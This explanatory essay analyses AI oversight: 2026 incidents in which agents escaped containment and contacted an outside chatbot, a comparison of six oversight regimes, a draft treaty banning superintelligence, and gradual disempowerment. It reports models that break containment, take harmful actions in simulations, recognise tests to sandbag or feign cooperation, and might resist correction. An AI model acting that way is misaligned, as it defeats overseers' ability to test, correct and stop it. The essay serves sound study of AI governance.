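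These are voluntary arrangements between companies and their suppliers. In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Such rules would cover companies that have not yet had an accident or checked for one. Anthropic's review suggests that the disclosure rule could matter most, because the company looked for incidents only after OpenAI had published its own failure. But OpenAI's announcement did not prevent the UK institute's incident, which began four days later.

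Security rules may also become less effective as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The models' own behaviour therefore has to improve too, and there is some sign that it has. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer Anthropic models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

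It will take a long time to tell whether Anthropic's new procedures work. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If that rate had not changed, the company would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing another 23,500 runs without a break-in. It would need about 70,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen, and more if break-ins come in clusters, as four of the six did.

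OpenAI's procedures were tested sooner. On 20 September, less than four weeks after the company had described its new controls, the controls in force failed to contain the agent that contacted an outside chatbot. But OpenAI responded much faster than it had in the summer. It stopped the training run and disclosed the incident within five days. Press accounts mention no damage beyond the unauthorised contact, but they don't establish whether the new controls limited the harm or the agent attempted less.

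## Six oversight arrangements compared

The companies involved in the 2026 test incidents wrote their own safety procedures and judged how well these had worked. An outside overseer would be more independent, but may understand the systems less well than their makers do. This gap, called capability asymmetry, is the structural cause considered here. If oversight fails because the laws are weak, legislators can strengthen them, but stronger laws won't help much if the gap itself defeats oversight. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements to see how oversight changes as the gap widens.

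### How Rost graded the arrangements

The AI systems in Rost's comparison range from simple statistical tools to frontier models. Courts in some American states use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The EU's AI Act covers everything from spam filters to general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies agree to share. These companies also govern themselves through voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's scaling policy. Rost added nuclear inspections as an analogy because many people have proposed a similar inspection agency for AI.

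He asked six questions about each arrangement:

- Legitimacy: do the people subject to its decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: can an independent body learn what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
- Corrigibility: can somebody outside correct, restrict or halt the system?
- Non-domination: can the people affected effectively challenge decisions?
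- Subsidiarity: does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it well?
- Resilience: does the arrangement have backups, so that one failure doesn't bring it down?

Rost devised the criteria and assigned every grade himself, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. He also runs an institute that studies this subject. Capability asymmetry increases from the top of the table to the bottom, except that nuclear inspection does not really fit the order.

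| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience | Strained or failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
| FDA devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | 3 |
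| Nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Not counted |
| UK institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 4 |
| Voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing | 6 |

The counts of strained or failing grades are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. They rise overall, but the FDA does better than the courts even though the devices it regulates are more sophisticated. Rost attributes this to the FDA's legal powers. It can recall a device and approve in advance a list of changes the manufacturer may make. Any change outside the list triggers a new review.

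A few different grades would change the pattern. Rost acknowledges that another rater could reasonably grade the EU as strained on subsidiarity and resilience, which would raise its count to 5, above the UK institute's. His definition of "adequate" corrigibility also requires that an authority has used its power, and he gives no example of the EU doing so. If that grade changed too, the EU's count would rise to 6, the same as the voluntary commitments', though its grades would be milder.

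The grades also don't measure harm. A secretive agency might stop dangerous models very effectively and still fail on legitimacy. Accountability, corrigibility and resilience bear most directly on whether oversight prevents harm. If we count only those, the numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

### When disclosure helps

COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, is hard to oversee mainly because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if they could see how it worked, so a law forcing disclosure would remove much of the problem. Researchers found that its predictions were only slightly better than those of untrained volunteers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores, but required written warnings and barred judges from making a score the deciding factor.

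Disclosure helps the FDA less, because its staff could review any one device but struggle with the total number, especially after workforce cuts of about 15 per cent. In the EU, standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical requirements, so opening their work to the public would help people see what the law means in practice. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent for inspectors to count. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it.

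Rost thinks disclosure stops working when the system recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or when a company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. He suggests that disclosure's success depends on whether the governed party adapts to oversight, rather than on how capable it is. Disclosure could then still govern a powerful climate model, but not a weaker system that reacted strategically.

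A company's control over its own assessment is a different obstacle from a model's reaction to a test. The company assesses itself because no law has given the job to anyone else, and a law could assign it. Disclosure has some value even before such a law exists. For example, OpenAI's account of its July break-in led Anthropic to search for incidents of its own. A model that behaves well only during tests is a more serious problem, because an independent inspector with full legal powers could still reach the wrong conclusion.

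### Models that recognise tests

Recent models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test. Given one test record and one real record at random, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time and the best model 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

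Li and colleagues measured an ability that models show when asked, which doesn't establish how often they think about it unprompted or act on it. There is other evidence that some do. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or present themselves as more cooperative than they are. The error can also go the other way, when a model behaves worse in a test because it believes that nothing it does there is real, as some of Anthropic's models did in the 2026 incidents.

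An inspector can still catch a model that recognises most tests but not all. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and misbehaves in the rest. If the tests are independent, it will get through 20 of them undetected only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). It is much more likely to escape detection if the tests all share a feature that identifies them as tests, or if it misbehaves only in a rare situation that testers can't imitate.

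Inspectors can also make it harder for models to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three methods: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behavior by altering the internal signals linked to this awareness. Rost doubts that full access to a model's weights would tell an inspector how it will behave after release, but the experiments Li and colleagues cite suggest that such access can at least help, and a law could require companies to grant it. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably also be better at hiding their awareness. Capability asymmetry is therefore already making tests less reliable, though the evidence doesn't show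 that it has made them useless.

### Stopping a system without understanding it

Rost argues that overseers need less understanding of a system to stop it than to oversee it in other ways. A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the model works, much as the FDA can recall a device whose inner workings its staff can't fully explain. If so, corrigibility could still be possible when the gap in understanding is too wide for overseers to follow the system's reasoning.

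The regulator still has to decide which systems to stop. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous one does society 100 units of harm, and stopping a safe one loses 20 units of benefit.

| Policy | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 10 |
| Stop everything | 18 |
| Stop models that fail a test which catches 80% of dangerous ones and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones | 5.6 |
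| The same, if dangerous models recognise the test and only 20% of them fail | 11.6 |

With a good test, the power to stop models nearly halves the loss. Without a test, the regulator does best by stopping nothing, so the power has no value. A test that dangerous models can fool is worse than none, because the regulator keeps stopping safe models and catches few dangerous ones. Once the loss from a dangerous release exceeds 180, however, stopping everything is better than stopping nothing, even for a regulator that can't tell the models apart.

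A regulator may also be able to act on visible damage, such as a break-in, without understanding the model that caused it. This works only if the damage can be repaired and somebody notices it in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

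An order to stop also has to work in practice. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A sufficiently capable system might also resist, a problem Rost discusses in his companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). A superintelligent system that accepts correction accepts limits it could overcome. It might do so because it shares its makers' values, because some design makes escape impossible at any level of capability, or because it concludes that keeping people's trust serves its purposes. Nobody has demonstrated any of these for a superintelligent system.

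Rost's grades don't test his claim well. He grades corrigibility as adequate or strong for sentencing, the FDA and the EU, but failing for the UK institute and strained for the companies. Its average grade falls more than any other criterion's between the first three arrangements and the two that deal only with frontier models. This doesn't refute Rost, because the UK institute has no legal power to block a release and no outsider could compel the companies to withdraw a model. But his sample includes no case of a strong legal power over a frontier model, so it can't show that one would work.

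### Failures that need new theory

The companion paper applies the same six criteria to an imagined superintelligent system with limited authority inside a government. It sorts the resulting failures by what might fix them.

| Kind of failure | Criteria | Possible cure |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Accountability, corrigibility | Technical progress, such as tools that reveal a model's reasoning |
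| Curable by design | Subsidiarity, resilience | Better institutions, such as several systems that check each other and courts that enforce limits on their authority |
| Needing new theory | Legitimacy, non-domination | A new account of how power can be justified to people who can't follow its reasons |

Rost marks corrigibility as contested because technical progress may never produce a system that reliably accepts correction. In his six-case study, he is more optimistic and treats corrigibility as something better institutions can improve. The two views are compatible if the six-case study is about today's systems and the other paper is about superintelligence, but then the optimistic view may not hold as capability grows.

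He demands new theory because existing accounts of legitimate power assume that rulers and ruled can understand one another. Legislators may not follow every argument a central bank makes, but they can compare inflation with the target and replace the governor. These checks are partly independent, so one can work when another fails. If a system is far more capable than everyone who oversees it, they may be unable to follow its reasons, judge its results or challenge its decisions, in which case all the checks fail together.

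That would be a serious political problem, but it would not rule out institutional remedies. A rule can reduce the chance of a disaster before philosophers agree on what makes it legitimate. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that humans could never follow. If better tools could reveal and explain a system's reasoning, the legitimacy problem would become a technical one. He considers most failures in the six existing arrangements contingent or fixable by design, but he sees the unreliability of tests as an early sign of a harder problem.

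### Weak rules or capable systems

Rost acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak institutions, because the most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest rules. The FDA has regulated since 1906, while companies made their first joint commitments on frontier AI in 2023. He notes that ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit the grades about as well. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, a pattern he considers too weak to support even a hypothesis.

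One comparison in the table holds capability roughly constant. The UK institute and the voluntary commitments both concern frontier models, often the same ones, so the difference between 4 and 6 is hard to attribute to the models. The companies' own engineers probably understand the models better than the institute's testers do, so the asymmetry would be smaller under the voluntary commitments, which have the worse grades. The institute, an outside body that can't compel anyone, still seems to have improved oversight, at least by Rost's criteria.

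The sample includes no case in which an authority enforces binding law on frontier models. Researchers could separate the causes by studying the same models under voluntary and binding rules, or by following one regulator, whose powers and staff stay constant, as it deals with successive models.

Researchers could combine the two by planting known flaws in models and measuring how many the overseers find. In a hypothetical example, overseers with voluntary access find 50 per cent of the flaws in an older model and 20 per cent in a newer one. If overseers with binding access find 70 per cent in the older model and 60 per cent in the newer one, binding access helps more as models improve. If they instead find 70 and 20 per cent, binding access no longer helps with the newer model, and capability is the main obstacle.

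### The EU's powers since August 2026

Rost wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. The EU has since begun to fill this gap in the sample. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

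Rost also described most of the EU's supervisory bodies as not yet operational. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the AI Board had met ten times, the Advisory Forum had elected its chairs, and the Scientific Panel was working with both. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Virkkunen has said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, so the same number of staff may be able to check less each year.

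The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, asking developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Both companies had filed reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. The office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare.

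It is unclear how far the law covers tests before release, during which the summer's incidents happened. Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, say that a research exemption excludes such tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission's power to stop models begins too late to prevent this kind of accident.

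None of this yet provides the comparison that Rost's study needs. Developers usually train and test one model for the whole world, so a safeguard that EU law requires may also protect Americans. Comparing Europe with America would then show no difference even if the law had a large effect. Comparing the months before and after August 2026 doesn't isolate the law's effect either, because models were improving and the July break-ins had already led companies to change their procedures.

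The Act's transition period for models released before 2 August 2025 may offer a better comparison. Models released shortly before and after that date should be about equally capable, so a difference in how well outsiders can check them would be evidence about the law's effect. But the same companies made both groups of models, may treat them alike, and could choose when to release them.

The UK institute has a longer record of overseeing successive models. Throughout that time it has had no power to compel companies, and the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. But the institute's remit changed twice in its first 15 months, and companies decide which models it can access. A fall in its success rate could therefore be due to reduced access just as easily as to more capable models.

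### State laws in America

California's SB 53 makes developers report serious incidents, but Rost notes that it gives the state no authority over whether they release a model. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether compulsory reporting improves oversight, but not whether a power to stop frontier models works. The number of reports would be a poor measure of that improvement, because if the law makes companies report more incidents, AI will appear to have become more dangerous.

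New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, so it has no enforcement record to compare. Laws in New York and Illinois, like the EU's, are also hard to evaluate because a company that changes its safety procedures to satisfy one state will probably use the new procedures everywhere, leaving no comparable models under the old ones.

California's revenue threshold might allow a narrower comparison between companies just above and just below it that train similar models. Very few companies would qualify, so researchers would have to examine how each one made its decisions instead of relying on averages.

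## The proposal to ban superintelligence by treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone no matter who built it, if the builder was "using anything remotely like current techniques". Regulators who oversee AI companies assume that a company could build a safe system if it were made to take enough care, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny this for superintelligence. They conclude that states must stop anyone from building one. Although few writers are more pessimistic about what companies can do, they propose a treaty that would be one of the most ambitious ever signed.

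### Why a better company would not help

Developers train an AI model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing down its goals. Nobody can read from those numbers how the model would act in situations that training did not cover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. A taste for sugar helped them survive, but people now satisfy it with calorie-free sweeteners, and they also use contraception. The desires that helped our ancestors pass on their genes can fail to do so in a different environment.

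Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to miss its target in the same way. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people because they could build a rival to it, or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from the first serious failure of a superintelligence because it would kill everyone.

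The argument applies to any developer. A careful company would test more and move more slowly, but it wouldn't know how to give the system the right goals either. If so, laws that make companies more careful would have almost no effect on this harm. A law that kept every company from building the system would still prevent the harm, so even this very pessimistic argument is compatible with an institutional remedy.

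### Objections to the premise

Many researchers think the danger is real but far from certain. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The figure appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president.

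Critics of the evolution analogy point out that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a model, notice a bad tendency and train it again. They add that today's models learn from human writing and mostly do what people ask. Scher and colleagues reply that users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' best efforts. They argue that if companies can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in its simulated break-in but still did serious harm in some runs.

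Another objection is that companies will reach superintelligence through a series of slightly stronger systems and can repair each one's faults before building the next. Supporters of the ban reply that the hardest problems may appear only when a system is too capable for people to recover from a mistake. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of much stronger ones, and nobody can test this directly without building the stronger system.

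OpenAI and Anthropic have both hoped to use AI to do safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the safety problem, or that people could trust their answers. They think systems capable enough to solve it would already be dangerous. They also doubt that society could simply build better defences, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop.

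None of these replies shows that extinction is nearly certain, but the case for a ban doesn't require that. Suppose that advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a 20-year ban would halve that risk but stop AI from preventing 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the total. On average, the ban would save 400 million lives, while 120 million people would die whom AI would have saved. The lives saved and lost would be equal if the original risk were 3 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could therefore reasonably oppose the ban, unless they also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

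### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and would be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the rules. The central rules limit training compute:

| Compute for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
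| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, except for uses the technical body considers safe, such as some medical models |

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This limit would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. The treaty couldn't recall those models, but it would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

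Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to move any chips. A group that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors could check for secret training with cameras and power measurements, or by repeating some of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

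The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to monitor, though about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

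If one state suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. But under the draft, every Executive Council member must consent to such an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would continue to spy on each other, but the veto power is a serious weakness in an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other.

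If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow any member to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a country trying to build a superintelligence, even if that country had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The threat would be most credible against smaller states. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States, the two countries most able to break the agreement, would risk nuclear war. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which each of these two countries could permanently shut down the other's chips remotely.

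### How falling compute needs weaken the limits

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To offer the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast, going from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. Elsewhere, Scher estimates that the compute latecomers need to catch up falls 20-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would reach one chip in 11 months. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

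This is why the proposal would restrict research as well as chips. It also includes testing the medium-sized models that the agreement allows, to see whether the same amount of compute is producing more capable systems. If it is, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change.

For the limit to take 20 years to fall from 16 chips to one, the research restrictions would have to slow the yearly improvement from 3-fold to about 1.15-fold. A ban on large training runs might help, because some efficiency gains seem to appear only at large scale. But a single discovery could make up for years of slowed progress. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They also concede that the agreement would not survive if someone succeeded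 with a different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips, which a handful of people might develop in secret.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that always or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't uninvent anything.

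Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If a government closed physics departments, other people would eventually make the same discovery, and if it confiscated glass, some would remain. A few people would use the method to destroy cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Bostrom regards this as luck, since nobody knew it before doing the physics.

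The hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

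- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also says it doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed. The first two features describe what police forces and international bodies can't do at present, and stronger institutions could change both. If the hypothesis is right, the probability of devastation is close to 1 under current institutions but could be much lower under others, so the hypothesis doesn't rule out institutional remedies.

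A ban on superintelligence would mainly address the second feature. Training the most advanced models still takes large data centres, which governments can find, so the difficulty is getting rival states to agree. If training ever needed so little compute that a small group could build a superintelligence at home, the first feature would matter more, and enforcing the treaty would require policing that no state can now do.

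### The danger of the remedy

Bostrom thinks that if an invention would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials, general protection would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. In some cases, the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention existed. But a government that can watch everyone can also crush any opposition, and a world government with no rivals might last indefinitely.

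Bostrom answers that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. They probably would, but nobody can be sure that the surveillance is necessary before the dangerous invention appears, and rulers who want more power have a reason to exaggerate the need. Suppose that a world authority would cut the chance of devastation from 20 to 5 per cent but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would be worth creating only if the tyranny were less than one and a half times as bad as the devastation.

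Narrower measures carry less of this risk. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The MIRI draft is also fairly narrow, since it would mostly monitor chips. But its controls on researchers are more intrusive, and it would give two governments great power over how the rest of the world uses AI.

Scher and colleagues argue that continuing on the present course would be worse for freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give unrivalled power to one to ten people. This reply better suits readers who reject Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that nobody could control such a system. For someone who accepts that premise, the alternative to the treaty is extinction, and almost any amount of surveillance would be preferable.

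### Whether states would agree

A 2026 analysis by the London think tank Chatham House calls cooperation on AI "near impossible". The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. International bodies can't enforce rules on either country, and governments increasingly disagree about what counts as evidence. Chatham House thinks lasting governance may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than coordination.

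The MIRI draft would require much of what Chatham House says China will refuse. A developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data before a medium-sized training run, and provide copies of the model on request. The draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors from taking data away, but a government that fears espionage may not find this enough.

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The White House did not give a starting date or explain which incidents would count, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. Chris McGuire, a former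 US official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (speech quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

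The same visit showed how far the United States and China are from a ban. Xi called for coordination on safety, but Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The meeting ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on technology sales to China, and China had threatened to respond. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

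These talks resemble the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues propose, which begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels. Limits on training come only in the later stages. A warning channel requires neither country to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence against Chatham House's view. A better test would be whether either government let foreign inspectors into a data centre or gave up a training run it wanted.

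Public demand for a ban is easier to find. A statement published in late 2025 calls for banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 133,000 people have signed, according to Rost, and the British House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. However, signing a statement takes very little effort and doesn't show that voters would accept slower growth or that governments would accept inspectors.

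### A ban that would fail and a ban nobody adopts

Some obstacles to the treaty could keep states from signing it, while others could keep it from working. People who dismiss the treaty as unrealistic often don't say which problem they mean.

| Obstacle | What it threatens | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A few chips become enough to train a dangerous model | Effectiveness | Research limits and stricter rules on chips |
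| A new kind of AI needs no specialised chips | Effectiveness | Monitoring researchers, though with little certainty |
| A member runs a secret project | Effectiveness | Inspections, spying and whistleblowers |
| The United States opposes global limits | Adoption | A crisis or a change of government |
| China won't expose its models and methods | Adoption | Checks that reveal fewer secrets |

If a treaty wouldn't work, its designers need to change it, because getting more countries to sign it won't help. If it would work but governments won't sign it, changing the design helps only if that removes one of their reasons for refusing. The present obstacles to adoption are severe, but they aren't evidence that inspectors would be unable to find large data centres or that a joint limit would fail to slow AI.

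Whether governments adopt a treaty also depends partly on how likely they think adoption is, so predictions that a treaty is impossible can make one less likely. If each country thinks the other will never sign, neither will prepare to verify an agreement, and both will have more reason to race.

A treaty to ban superintelligence could fail if states adopt it too late. Scher and colleagues said in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it, partly because it focuses on preventing new training. If existing models could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used them for, which is harder. Scher and colleagues didn't think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable of doing that much research. That judgment looks weaker now that Anthropic says Claude writes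 most of the company's code.

If Chatham House is right that agreement will come only after a crisis, governments could still prepare for one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop. If a crisis made leaders willing to sign in 2029, countries that started this work in 2026 might have the technology ready, while those that started in 2029 would have to rely on physical inspections until at least 2031. Preparation won't help if the first crisis is the extinction the treaty was supposed to prevent, so a government that waits is relying on a smaller disaster coming first.

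## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of working institutions

A building code, a fine or a treaty needs a government that has some reason to protect its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove that reason, even if no AI system ever escapes or attacks anyone. The structural cause is competition to replace human work with cheaper AI. Unlike the other causes considered so far, it damages the institutions that would have to respond. The argument also appeared at a machine-learning conference as a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting an experiment.

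### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that states, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People control these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers who will obey and a population that mostly consents. A company needs staff and customers, and a culture needs people to write its songs and teach its children. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

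If AI can do the work, institutions depend less on people. People's deliberate control over institutions weakens too, because those without wages have less to spend and voters may be unable to follow what an automated ministry is doing. AI may also be more effective than people at acting on harmful incentives that already exist. For example, a company that profits from addictive products could use AI to make them more addictive.

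Losses in one domain then make the others harder to defend. Companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for rules that favour more of it, and AI-written media can make those rules popular. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence events or even secure what they need to live. Nobody has to intend this result, because a manager who keeps human staff may lose business to one who doesn't.

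One system can compensate for another only while it still serves people itself. If wages collapse, for example, the state could pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their livelihood when it needed them least.

### A state that stops living on wages

For example, a hypothetical country might tax wages at 35 per cent and income from capital, including the profits of AI companies, at 15 per cent. Its government might later raise the tax on capital income to 20 per cent.

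| | Before automation | Early automation | Late automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 112 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 82 | 190 |
| Tax revenue | 27 | 22.8 | 41.5 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 78% | 46% | 8% |

In the early stage the economy grows by 12 per cent but revenue falls by 16 per cent, because income has moved to where taxes are lower. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of the European Union. If public services expand with demand, further automation of the public sector worsens the fiscal position of all but two member states. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make the problem worse.

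By the late stage, the government is richer than ever and hardly needs workers. Before automation, a month-long general strike would have stopped the machines and cost the state about 8 per cent of its annual revenue. After it, the same strike costs 0.7 per cent because the machines keep running.

The late stage depends on the government being able to tax AI profits, which may be difficult. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of Britain, ordinary corporate tax captures almost none of the surplus from AI, because firms pay that surplus to the owners of the technology as a deductible licence fee. A tax on robots also misses it. Britain would need a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the fees as they leave the country. A state would be short of money without such a tax, but adopting one might make it dependent on AI for its income. More competition between AI suppliers would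 shrink the surplus and spread the benefit to customers, but would leave the government less to tax.

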